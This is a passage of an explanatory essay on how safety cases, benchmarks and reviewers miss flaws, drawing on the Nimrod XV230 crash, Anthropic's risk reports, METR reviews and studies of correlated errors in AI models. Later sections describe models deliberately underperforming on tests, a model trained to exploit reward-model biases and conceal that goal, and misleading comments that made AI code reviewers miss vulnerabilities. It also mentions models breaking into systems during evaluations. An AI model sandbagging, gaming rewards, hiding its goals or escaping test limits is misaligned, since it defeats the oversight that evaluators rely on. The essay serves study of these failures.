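The distinction isn't absolute, because problems can pass from one model to another through shared training data and training environments. Anthropic found milder forms of the biased reasoning in earlier models, though it has generally become less common over time. Benchmarks also change less than they should, partly because correcting a wrong answer, in MMLU for example, means that new scores are no longer strictly comparable with old ones. Researchers have to choose between a more accurate answer key and comparable scores, a choice programmers seldom face when they fix a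 bug.

The flaws in the table lasted between several months and about a decade, while the software vulnerabilities that Alexopoulos and colleagues studied lasted an average of 4 years. Most of these evaluations were only a few years old, so the comparison doesn't show that people find flaws in evaluations sooner. Calendar time also understates the effect of a flaw in a test that developers use on every new model. In its eighteen months of use, SWE-bench Verified influenced what companies said about several generations of models. OpenAI says that measuring progress in the skill it tests was also part of the framework the company uses to decide which safeguards a model needs.

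## Are safety cases re-questioned or only updated?

Test results affect a safety decision only through an argument about what they mean, and that argument can also be flawed. Engineers in other industries have worked with such arguments for much longer, and their best-documented failure involves the Nimrod, a patrol aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, killing all 14 people on board. The fleet's safety case had been completed in 2005.

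### The Nimrod's safety case

In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), his investigation of the wider causes, the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed from a valve during refuelling. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, which retells the story as a warning, says this fuel could run back along the outside of the aircraft and seep back in further aft. There it could reach a pipe carrying very hot air. The manufacturers had fitted this pipe in about 1969, extended the hot-air system in about 1979 and added permanent equipment for mid-air refuelling in about 1989, so the danger grew in stages over twenty years. Quite possibly no part of the aircraft malfunctioned that day.

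From September 2002, regulations required safety cases for military aircraft. BAE Systems, the Nimrod's manufacturer, did the first two phases of its safety case, a Ministry of Defence project team did the third, and the defence company QinetiQ was the independent adviser. The review's executive summary, reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, describes a widespread assumption among them that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they thought they were documenting something they already knew.

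Those 30 years were weaker evidence than they seemed. The permanent refuelling equipment dated from about 1989, so by 2005 the fleet had flown with the full combination of fuel and hot pipe for only about 16 of those years. Suppose that this combination gave the fleet a 1 in 50 chance of a catastrophic fire each year. The chance of getting through 16 years without one would be 0.98¹⁶, or 72%. The clean record would therefore be only about 1.4 times as likely for a fleet without this danger as for one with it.

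Everyone was so confident that nobody compared the safety case with the aircraft. The Military Aviation Authority lists several statements in it that were false.

| Statement in the safety case | Actual aircraft |
|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protected the compartment | The compartment had neither |
| The hot pipe was in use only while the engines started | Crews used it routinely throughout the flight |
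| Insulation kept the surface of the hot-air pipes cooler | The insulation had gaps, and some parts had none |
| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | By 2006 there was about one leak a fortnight |

If the last estimate applied to a whole aircraft, about 3,000 Nimrods would have to fly day and night to produce one leak a fortnight. Someone could have corrected these statements by looking into the compartment, asking a crew or counting entries in the maintenance records. But Haddon-Cave says in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017) that nobody at the Nimrod's base had helped to write the safety case and very few people there knew it existed.

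BAE Systems had listed the fire danger from the hot pipe as Hazard H73, but hadn't properly assessed it. The company left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", and H73 was both. At handover meetings in 2004, it gave the impression that it had finished the work and deliberately did not disclose how much remained. The project team failed to read the reports carefully, and QinetiQ approved the work without having read any of them. The project team then judged the outstanding hazards itself and rated H73 "tolerable". By then the team had the manufacturer's analysis and an independent adviser's approval, but neither company had properly examined the hazard. OpenSSL's users made a similar mistake when they assumed that other people were reading the code.

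There were also warnings. Fuel had been leaking since the 1970s, and Haddon-Cave thinks people had come to see the leaks as normal. In November 2004 a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod. These warnings are better evidence of habituation than anything in the history of the old software flaws, though the habituation is still an investigator's judgement after the event.

### Do safety cases invite confirmation bias?

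Leveson, who investigated the Therac-25 accidents, thinks the safety case format is at fault. In her slides *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, she writes that people can always find an argument and evidence that something is safe, whether it is or not, and that they will concentrate on this evidence if their goal is to prove safety. This resembles the positive test strategy. She doesn't think review by others solves the problem. In a message quoted in the mailing-list thread *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, she says reviewers have the same bias as the people who write the cases.

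In his investigation of the Nimrod accident, Haddon-Cave counted the safety case as one of seven factors, along with poor design, the leaks, an ageing aircraft and budget cuts. Leveson overstates his conclusion when she says the investigation placed primary responsibility on the use of safety cases. He called safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly, though he wanted to rename them "risk cases" and give the people who fly and maintain an aircraft a major role in writing them. He shared Leveson's main complaint that safety case writers argue a system is safe instead of asking what could make it unsafe.

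Leveson prefers to begin with a possible accident and search for every way it could happen. She reports that such an analysis of a missile defence system found so many ways to launch a missile by mistake that it delayed testing and deployment by six months. In many of these scenarios every component worked as intended, as may have been the case on XV230. Leveson invented the method and her example had no comparison group, so it doesn't show that a careful safety case would have found less. She also favours detailed rules based on past accidents. Such rules suit aircraft better than AI models, which have a much shorter history of accidents.

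Accident statistics don't settle the dispute either. Leveson (2011), in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. Peter Wilkinson, in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, calls this a bold statement. Offshore drilling would be dangerous under any rules, so a fair comparison would need similar oil fields under different rules. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who study safety cases, find the criticism about confirmation bias credible, but point out that it's also unknown whether most other safety activities are effective.

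### Putting the objections into the case

One reply to Leveson is to keep the argument for safety but have its writers try to refute it. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) proposes that the writers actively search for and record defeaters, which are reasons that, if true, would invalidate a step of the safety case. For the Nimrod, one defeater would have been "this compartment may have no fire suppression system". The writers would then have had to refute it with evidence, change the argument or openly accept the remaining doubt.

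Bloomfield and Rushby also propose counterclaims and countercases, in which somebody argues for the opposite conclusion. Someone assigned to argue that a Nimrod could catch fire in flight would have needed only four facts:

1. Fuel can overflow during refuelling and run back into the aircraft.
2. The hot pipe is in the compartment where this fuel can collect.
3. The pipe is in use during flight.
4. The compartment has no system to put out a fire.

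People who worked with the Nimrod could have supplied all four facts. Earlier refuelling had shown that fuel could escape from the valve and get back inside the aircraft. To write a countercase, somebody would have had to look for these facts and put them together.

Bloomfield and Rushby also recommend measuring how strongly each piece of evidence supports a claim. One way is to divide the probability of the evidence if the claim is true by its probability if the claim is false, as in the calculation that gave 1.4 for the Nimrod's clean record. A result close to 1 means the evidence hardly supports the claim.

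Writing down objections doesn't guarantee that anyone will deal with them. BAE Systems' open hazards were in effect a list of unresolved doubts, but the project team and QinetiQ still signed off the work. The Military Aviation Authority draws on an article by Tim Kelly, a safety researcher, who writes that a safety case needs one person skilled at building the argument and another skilled at challenging it, and organisations often overlook the second.

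There is very little evidence on whether recorded defeaters, countercases or independent challenge prevent accidents, or even expose more flaws. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) shows how to apply Bloomfield and Rushby's method to AI, but not whether the method catches mistakes. *CoDefeater* (2024) proposes using language models to find defeaters, which could make the search much less work, but a model that reads only the document cannot inspect the system it describes.

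Researchers could test these methods by planting false premises in safety cases and counting how many reviewers find them with and without being required to argue the opposite. The closest existing evidence is the experiment in which code reviewers found security problems more often when told to look for them. This is somewhat encouraging, but those reviewers read a short piece of code, not an argument spread over hundreds of pages.

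### An argument from inability

AI researchers began to adapt safety cases to advanced models in 2024. Joshua Clymer and colleagues distinguished four arguments a developer can make: that the model cannot cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would stop it, that it would not try even if it could, or that trustworthy AI advisers vouch for its safety. Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, concluded that developers could already write rudimentary safety cases, but that safety cases for future systems would probably require significant research breakthroughs.

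The simplest kind of safety case is an argument from inability. In an invented example, a company wants to show that its model cannot break into a well-defended corporate network on its own. It gives the model 40 hacking tasks meant to stand in for a real attack. The model solves 6, and the company concludes that the risk is low. This conclusion depends on at least seven premises.

| Premise | Does another run of the same tasks check it? | A better check |
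|---|---|---|
| The model solves few of the tasks | Yes | |
| A model that could break into a real network would solve most of them | No | Give the tasks to people who can break into such networks |
| The evaluators brought out the model's full ability | No | Pay another team to raise the score |
| The model did not fail on purpose | No | Train it on similar tasks and see whether the score jumps |
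| The harness and grader work | No | Run a known solution through them |
| Nobody will make the model more capable after its release | No | Add better tools and test it again |
| Breaking in without help is the danger that matters | No | Ask what harm a less capable model could do |

Another run therefore checks only whether the model still solves few of the tasks. To see how much this matters, suppose the company starts with a 20% probability that the model is dangerous. A harmless model always fails the tests. If the tests are sound, a dangerous model fails a round by chance 10% of the time. But there is also a 5% chance that the tests are a poor substitute for a real attack, and that even a dangerous model would fail every round. After n independent rounds, the chance that a dangerous model has failed all of them is

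F = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1ⁿ,

and the probability that the model is dangerous is

0.2F / (0.2F + 0.8).

This comes to 3.5% after one round and 1.5% after two, but further rounds can never bring it below 1.2%. If the company instead examines whether the tests resemble a real attack, and reduces its doubt about this from 5% to 1%, the lower limit drops to about 0.25%.

The argument also weakens with each more capable model, even if every premise and test result stays the same. If the company starts with a 60% probability that a newer model is dangerous, the same unbroken series of failures cannot bring that probability below 7%. These numbers are invented, and real ones would be hard to justify. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* notes that Bloomfield and Rushby attach little meaning to absolute probabilities for a case's main claims and recommend them only for comparisons.

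### Safety cases that update themselves

Buhl and colleagues called for research on when and how developers should update a safety case after releasing a model. Later in 2024, Carmen Cârlan and colleagues proposed "dynamic" safety cases, which are partly automated. Safety case authors write claims in a form that software can check against current information about the system. They also attach measurements to important claims and set a threshold for each measurement. If a measurement crosses its threshold, or a claim no longer matches the system, the software marks the affected parts of the argument for people to revise.

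A dynamic safety case might well have saved the Nimrod. Comparing the safety case with a correct parts list would have shown that the compartment had no fire suppression system. Within weeks, a running count of fuel leaks would have contradicted the estimate of one leak per million hours. But no measurement would have covered fuel running back from the overflow valve, because BAE Systems had not identified that danger.

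With a dynamic safety case, a company thus re-examines a premise only if somebody has written it down and found a way to measure it. In the hacking example, the company could count real break-ins by its model and compare them with what it had predicted from the 40 tasks. This would check whether the tests reflect the real danger, which running more tests would not. It works only if somebody notices the break-ins, and at first nobody noticed those in Anthropic's evaluations.

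Britain's nuclear industry treats updating and re-questioning as separate duties. According to June 2026 guidance from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), operators must keep the safety case in line with everyday changes to the plant. They must also periodically review the whole case, which ONR expects at least every ten years unless they have a strong reason to wait longer. The review should be "open minded and challenging" and must not simply assert that existing procedures are safe. Operators must compare the plant with current standards, look at experience elsewhere in the world and check the actual condition of the equipment. However, operators lead these reviews, and ONR does not assess every one.

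Companies often reuse tests and arguments from one AI model to the next, so they could schedule a full review of them after a certain number of models, or whenever a new model's abilities clearly exceed those the arguments were written for. A ten-year interval would make no sense, because companies replace models within months.

### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic has published several reports that are close to safety cases. In the first, a 2025 pilot, it argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic also argued that this assessment applied to future models within a specified scope. A company that relies on such a claim can release a new model within the scope without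 making a new argument, so the limits of the scope are important.

In February 2026 Anthropic wrote a new sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6 instead of relying on the old one. It also wrote a broader risk report with a section on the danger of models automating AI research and development. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) shows that some of that section's premises were quite different from those in the pilot.

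| Premise | Pilot report, 2025 | February 2026 | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The risk of sabotage is very low | Stated for Opus 4 and 4.1 | Stated again for Opus 4.6 | Carried over, then raised to "low" in September 2026 |
| The conclusion extends to future models | Yes, within a specified scope | Not in the research section, which covers only Opus 4.6 and less capable models | Dropped for that risk |
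| Survey answers are good evidence of what a model can do | Not central to the argument | Part of the research section | New, and METR challenged it |
| The danger from automated research begins with full automation | Outside the pilot's subject | Implied in the research section | New, and METR challenged it |

Sabotage and automated research are different risks, so the comparison is not exact. Still, the narrower scope immediately left Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model, out of the research section.

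METR's two objections concern premises, not test results. It cited its earlier research showing that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers from surveys of this kind. It also argued that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it, and that this too could add to the risk. If METR is right, a test of whether a model can fully replace researchers could give a correct result without detecting that risk.

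METR's reviews led to some changes. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted version of its sabotage report. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR found the evidence generally clear but said more analysis would improve it in places. Anthropic sent a revised version on March 3, and METR wrote a second review. In a post introducing the two reviews, METR (2026) said it expected the public report to change in the same way.

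The research section went through a similar process. METR reviewed the April 27 text, then wrote an updated review that accounted for the changes it expected Anthropic to make, and published both reviews in May. The updated review still contains both objections, so the expected changes had not fully resolved them. The reviewers questioned the premises but could not make Anthropic drop them.

Anthropic published another risk report in August 2026. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) writes that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, could request an outside review of the report but had not done so. The report covered events up to July 15, just before Anthropic discovered the break-ins. The company raised its estimate of the risk in September because of those incidents, not because of a scheduled review of the assumptions behind it.

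Outside reviewers can also build their own argument instead of judging the developer's. In the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR made its own assessment of the risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. This is somewhat like a countercase, though METR was not obliged to argue that the companies were unsafe. Reviewers who build their own argument are less likely to adopt a developer's idea of which dangers matter, but they still depend on the developer for access and information.

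### Will outside auditors examine the assumptions?

Many more outside reviews may follow. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump in September 2026 on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They have since agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) adds that standards for controls and reviews by company boards are to follow in January.

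Monitoring the safety of models could include questioning the assumptions behind a safety argument, but it is unclear whether the auditors will have the authority to do so. The stated commitments mostly concern controls, the procedures a company uses to manage risk. An auditor of controls might ask whether a company checks that its test environments have no internet access, and whether staff carried out the check each time. Those questions would have been valuable at Anthropic. But the same auditor could approve the procedure for surveying staff without asking whether a survey can show what a model is able to do.

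Haddon-Cave found this weakness in audits of military safety cases, which tended to examine process rather than substance. He quotes a former railway inspector who told the earlier inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove train crash that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case was adequate. The January standards could prevent this by requiring auditors to list the premises of each safety argument, say which ones they examined, and publish the objections the company had not resolved. Auditors would also need enough time and access to do this. QinetiQ had the title of independent adviser on the Nimrod, but it approved the work without reading the reports.

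## What makes a new check find what earlier checks missed?

An outside auditor who reads every report may still overlook the same problems as everybody before. Suppose that 80% of a program's flaws are easy, and a reviewer misses each of them with probability 0.2. The other 20% are hard, and a reviewer misses each of those with probability 0.9. On average, one reviewer misses

0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.34,

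or 34% of the flaws. If one reviewer's misses had nothing to do with another's, five reviewers would all miss only 0.34⁵ of the flaws, or about 0.5%. They actually miss

0.8 × 0.2⁵ + 0.2 × 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.12,

or 12%, and nearly all of these are hard flaws.

| Reviewers | Flaws they all miss, if misses were independent | Flaws they all miss in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 34% |
| 2 | 12% | 19% |
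| 5 | 0.5% | 12% |
| 10 | 0.002% | 7% |
| 20 | practically none | 2.4% |

Reducing the share of flaws that every reviewer misses to 0.5% takes 35 reviewers, although five would be enough if their misses were independent. The reviewers in this example never talk or see each other's notes, so their misses are correlated only because the same flaws are hard for all of them.

### The general formula

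Let θ be the share of reviewers who would miss a particular flaw, here 0.2 or 0.9. The probability that N reviewers, picked at random, all miss a flaw is the average of θᴺ over all flaws:

P(all N miss) = E[θᴺ].

For two reviewers, this equals

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ),

where the variance Var(θ) measures how much flaws differ in difficulty. In the example this is 0.116 + 0.078 = 0.194, the 19% in the table. Misses are independent only if every flaw is equally hard.

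Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, derived this for a different purpose. Engineers hoped to make critical software safer by having several teams write the same program separately, running all the versions and taking a majority vote. In the original model, θ is the share of programmers whose program fails on a particular input. In one example, a program fails on average on 1 input in 5,000, and no input makes more than a tenth of the programs fail. If failures were independent, five versions would bring the failure rate of the vote below one in a billion. With the variation in difficulty they assumed, reaching that rate takes 17 versions. They had no data on how much difficulty varies, so these numbers only illustrate the effect. They also showed that on an input where more than half of the programs fail, adding versions makes the vote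 more likely to fail.

A second check can do better if it finds different things hard. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, a follow-up, shows that teams using different methods are less likely to fail together. For methods A and B,

P(both miss) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B),

and the covariance is negative if the flaws that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other. Suppose that a tool misses 90% of the easy flaws in the example but only 20% of the hard ones. Used alone it is poor, since it misses 76% of all flaws. But four reviewers and this tool together miss only 2.7%, compared with 12% for five reviewers. A project that picks its fifth check by how many flaws it finds alone would choose the reviewer, and would be wrong.

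### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In 1986, Knight and Nancy Leveson, the critic of safety cases, tested the assumption of independence in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote the same program from the same specification. It had to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students could not discuss the task with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a 28th program that they had examined very thoroughly.

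Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the tests. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, including two tests on which eight failed. If the programs had failed independently, each at the same rate as before, about 126 tests would have had more than one failure.

About half of the flaws occurred in more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in mathematics but not on a computer that keeps only a limited number of digits. When checking whether three points lie on a straight line, others forgot one of the two ways this can happen. Knight and Leveson thought the specification did not cause the mistakes. Studying at the same university did not explain them either, because every shared flaw in their preliminary analysis had occurred at both universities. The programmer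 with the most experience of such systems made several of the same mistakes.

The researchers limited their conclusion to this one problem. The programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines, and most of the programmers had less than a year of work experience. The experiment also studied how people write code, not how they review it. Still, somebody who believes comparing cosines is safe would probably approve a colleague's program that does it.

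*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents, using 69 combinations of agent software, model and programming language. Groups of versions were more reliable on average than single programs. This is compatible with the earlier result, because redundancy can help even when failures coincide, though less than it would if failures were independent.

### Many eyes

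The formula partly supports Eric Raymond's saying that enough eyeballs make all bugs shallow, because if θ is below 1 for every flaw, enough reviewers will almost certainly find them all. But a 90% chance of finding a flaw requires 22 reviewers if θ is 0.9 and 230 if it is 0.99, and few files have had 230 careful readers. In his fuller version, Raymond claims more modestly that with enough testers and developers, "almost every problem will be characterized quickly and the fix obvious to someone", which is as much about diagnosing problems as about discovering them.

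Meneely and Williams (2009) tested the saying in *Secure Open Source Collaboration*, using a version of the Linux kernel from the company Red Hat. Files that nine or more developers had changed were 16 times as likely to have a known vulnerability as other files. In 2010 they added Wireshark, a program for inspecting network traffic, and the programming language PHP. In all three projects, files that six or more developers had changed were at least four times as likely to have a vulnerability as other files.

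This is a weak refutation, because the count covers people who changed a file, not people who read it, and every change is a chance to add a flaw. Large, central files also attract more developers, more mistakes and more people looking for vulnerabilities. *Investigating the Relationship between Developer Collaboration and Software Security* (Meneely, 2011) reports that vulnerable kernel files averaged 14 changes and the other files 4. It calls the other files "neutral" instead of safe because they might contain undiscovered vulnerabilities. Files with nine or more developers also made up less than a tenth of the vulnerable files.

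A later study tests Raymond's claim more directly because it counts reviewers. Meneely, Tejeda and colleagues (2014) analysed 159,254 code reviews and 667 vulnerabilities in the Chromium browser. Files with more reviewers were more likely to be vulnerable, even after adjusting for file size. Developers may ask more people to review risky code, so the extra reviewers did not necessarily cause the vulnerabilities. But files were less likely to be vulnerable if their reviewers had previously taken part in reviews of security fixes. In the formula, a reviewer with that experience probably has a lower θ for the flaws that other reviewers find hard.

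### Are AI reviewers blind to different things?

AI models could differ enough from a project's earlier reviewers to find flaws those reviewers missed. But the models could also be so similar to each other that ten would find little more than one.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models. On one public leaderboard, two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, when random choice would give 33%. On another, they did so 42% of the time, when random choice would give 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did pairs of more accurate models from different companies.

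Some of this agreement may be spurious. Both leaderboards used questions from the MMLU family of benchmarks, and the answer key for the original MMLU has many mistakes. Suppose the key is wrong for 6% of questions and two models each score 88%. If both models answer those 6% correctly, half of the answers marked wrong for each model are correct answers that they share. Better models would then seem to make more similar mistakes just because they are right more often. This can't be the whole explanation, since Kim and colleagues also found correlated errors when 20 models rated job applicants' résumés.

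In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) likewise found, across 130 models, that mistakes became more similar as models became more capable. They also had nine models judge other models' answers without an answer key. The judges favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, rated a smaller Qwen model with 41% accuracy above a Llama model with 51%. A judge that shares a misconception with the model it is grading will mark the resulting mistake as correct.

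The effect on a panel of judges can be large. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. If the errors of k judges have an average correlation of φ, their votes carry about as much information as

k / [1 + (k − 1)φ]

independent votes. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, this comes to 2.18. However many similar judges joined the panel, it could never exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such question. When they all agreed, they were right 91% of the time.

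In Kohli's experiment, the right answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. A model that reads sentences more literally than most people do would be marked wrong, so part of the correlation may reflect a shared style of reading. But models also make the same errors on tasks with firmer answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Every model was wrong on the same 5.2% of open-ended mathematics problems, whereas a statistical model that already allowed for correlation had predicted 2.3%.

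These results matter less when models search for flaws than when they vote on answers. For 98.4% of the questions in the Colombian test, at least one of the 15 models was right, but voting provided no way to identify which one. A team looking for memory errors can check each report by running the program. If one model out of 15 reports a crash and the team reproduces it, the crash is confirmed whatever the other 14 reported. Correlated errors do the most damage where there is no reliable way to check an answer, for example when models judge whether a safety argument is sound.

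A common piece of advice is to take the second model from a different company. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured what this achieves. They had pairs of models judge statements, and asked how often both accepted a false one. If the two models accept false statements at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, both accept a false statement with probability

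p₁p₂ + ρ √[p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)].

When Gorbett and colleagues used one method to read models' verdicts from their internal activity, pairing models from different families lowered ρ from 0.36 to 0.26. The share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another method it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The formula explains why so little changed. If both models accept 20% of false statements, reducing ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers the shared errors from 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping ρ at 0.36 but using models that each accept only 15% lowers them to 6.8%. A more accurate second model may therefore reduce shared errors more than an unrelated one.

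None of these studies compares models with human reviewers on the same code. The old flaws that models found in OpenBSD and FFmpeg suggest that some flaws are very hard for people to find but less hard for models, which would make models useful as a new check. But we know about these flaws because models found them, so a fair comparison would also need to include flaws that people catch and models miss.

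Like human reviewers, AI reviewers seem too ready to believe what others write about the code. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises several experiments. Shahriar and colleagues added notes to functions, such as a claim that an automated analysis had marked them safe, and the notes influenced all eight models they studied. The notes mainly changed how readily a model called code flawed, rather than how well it told flawed code from sound code. Other researchers wrote misleading descriptions of changes and refined them until working review systems missed 32 of 33 real vulnerabilities. Cruder descriptions sometimes backfired by raising suspicion. Thornton, however, found that misleading comments had no significant effect on frontier models in a benchmark of 100 samples.

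The 32 of 33 result is a worst case in which the attacker could keep trying. A mistaken comment written in good faith, like the one in the Linux file server, is probably less persuasive. An easy precaution is to hide comments the model cannot verify, which worked better in one of the experiments than telling the model to distrust them. But comments also explain what the code is for, so a project might have one model read the code with comments and another read it without them.

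### Estimating what nobody found

People can measure how many flaws a check misses by planting some and counting how many it catches. In mutation testing, a program makes small changes to the code, such as replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to", and runs the tests on each altered version. If the tests still pass, they would miss that mistake. For example, suppose a programmer tests a correct isLeapYear function with only the years 2019, 2023, 2024 and 2028. A version without the century rule passes, so the programmer adds 1900. A version that wrongly treats 2000 as an ordinary year still passes until the programmer adds 2000.

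Mutation testing works much less well if the programmer forgot the century rule, because it only measures how well the tests check the code that was written. Changing the 4 in the faulty isLeapYear to a 2 produces a version that passes the four-year test, so the programmer adds 2022 to the tests to catch the change. The tests may now catch every small change to the code and still not include 1900, because no small change to this code involves centuries.

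Reviewers can also use planted flaws to estimate the total number of real ones. If they find 80% of the planted flaws, they have presumably found about 80% of the real ones. But this is only true if the two kinds are equally hard to find, and people tend to plant easy ones. In the example with 100 flaws, one reviewer finds 66. If all the planted flaws are easy, the same reviewer finds 80% of them, so the estimated total is 66/0.8, or about 83. By that estimate about 17 flaws remain, when there are really 34.

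AI researchers have planted flaws in models too. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to seek high scores from reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. They used invented documents to teach the model that reward models have odd biases, such as giving recipes higher scores if they include chocolate, and trained it to exploit some of these biases. The model then also exploited biases that it had only read about. The researchers also trained it not to reveal its goal when users asked.

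Four teams had three days to find a goal planted in a model. Three of them received the model's parameters and training data, and all three succeeded, with methods that included searching the data and interpreting the model's internal activity. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies, and it failed. This suggests that access matters a great deal, but only one team lacked it and there was only one planted goal. The three successes are also compatible with a fairly unreliable method, because if each team had only a 40% chance, all three would still succeed 6% of the time. The teams also knew that there was something to find, which auditors normally don't.

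*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) used an auditing game to study models that hide their abilities. One team prepared five models, some of which deliberately did badly on certain tasks, and another team could not reliably identify those models. Training a model on a single correct example restored the hidden ability, but it sometimes raised the scores of honest models too. A company that trains its model on similar tasks to see whether the score jumps should therefore expect some false alarms.

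Capture-recapture needs no planted flaws. Biologists use it to count fish. They catch and mark some, release them, make a second catch, and see how many of those fish already have a mark. If a tenth of the second catch does, the first catch was probably about a tenth of all the fish. For two reviewers who find n₁ and n₂ flaws, with m in common, the estimated total is

n₁ × n₂ / m.

In the example with 100 flaws, each reviewer finds 66 on average. Both find about 51 of the same flaws, nearly all of them easy, and together they find about 81. The estimated total is 66 × 66 / 51.4, or about 85, which suggests that about 4 flaws remain, although the actual number is about 19. The estimate is too low because the reviewers are good at finding the same flaws. This increases their overlap, and a larger overlap lowers the estimated total.

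The estimate can also be too high. Suppose the second check is the tool that is good at hard flaws, and it finds 24, of which the reviewer has found only 8. The estimate is 66 × 24 / 8, or 198, almost twice the true number. So a project needs some idea of whether its two checks are alike before it can interpret the result. Google and Anthropic both found the EDK II flaw, which was a recapture in this sense, but we can learn little from one shared flaw unless both companies also publish how many others they found.

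For AI models, Gorbett and colleagues propose a check that proves some errors without an answer key. They give two models both a statement and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. If both models accept both statements, they share an error. In their tests, up to 37% of the statements that two models both accepted were false, and contradictions alone proved that at least 11% were false. The check misses models that are consistently wrong, and a model trained to be consistent may rarely contradict itself while still making many mistakes.

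### Going after the assumptions

Four procedures test a check's assumptions directly. The easiest is to give the grader answers known to be wrong. For the company that lets a model look after its servers, this means emptying the backup folder by hand and running the grading script. The script still reports a pass, which reveals the flaw within a minute. The best evidence for this procedure comes from τ-bench, where it revealed that the grader gave credit for doing nothing. If a grader accepts 5% of wrong answers, testing it with 60 varied wrong answers has a 95% chance of exposing the problem. Correct answers in an unusual form are just as useful, because they reveal graders that are too strict, as many in SWE-bench Verified are.

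The objection to testing a grader with wrong answers is that people try only the ones they can imagine, which is another example of the positive test strategy. It helps to include wrong answers that weaker models actually gave, and to ask a model to pass the test without doing the task. If the grader is a model, its mistakes also depend on which model's work it grades. Kim and colleagues found that a grader overrates models that are less accurate than itself, so they recommend checking each pair of grader and graded model against known answers.

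Another procedure is to write down each assumption together with an event after which nobody should rely on it without checking it again. An ordinary list of assumptions goes out of date. The comment in the Linux file server recorded the reasoning behind the 112 bytes, but the flaw remained next to it for 23 years because nothing prompted anyone to redo the calculation.

| Assumption | Expires when | Quick check |
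|---|---|---|
| No list has more than 2³⁰ items | Ordinary computers have more than 4 gigabytes of memory | Calculate the middle of two very large positions |
| The speed variable stays below 32,767 | Engineers move the software to another rocket | Run the software with the new trajectory |
| No slice has the number 65,535 | Somebody reorganises the decoder | Decode a frame with 65,536 slices |
| The test environment has no internet access | The supplier or the network settings change | Try to open an outside address |

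Writing such a line takes minutes, and a program can perform some of the checks automatically. But all the evidence comes from cases like these, where we already know which assumption failed. No controlled trial shows that people would have written the right lines in advance. Engineers who don't realise they are making an assumption won't list it, and a long list may encourage reviewers to tick off its items instead of thinking about what is missing. A list probably works best for assumptions that somebody made consciously and later people forgot, as with Ariane 5's unprotected variables.

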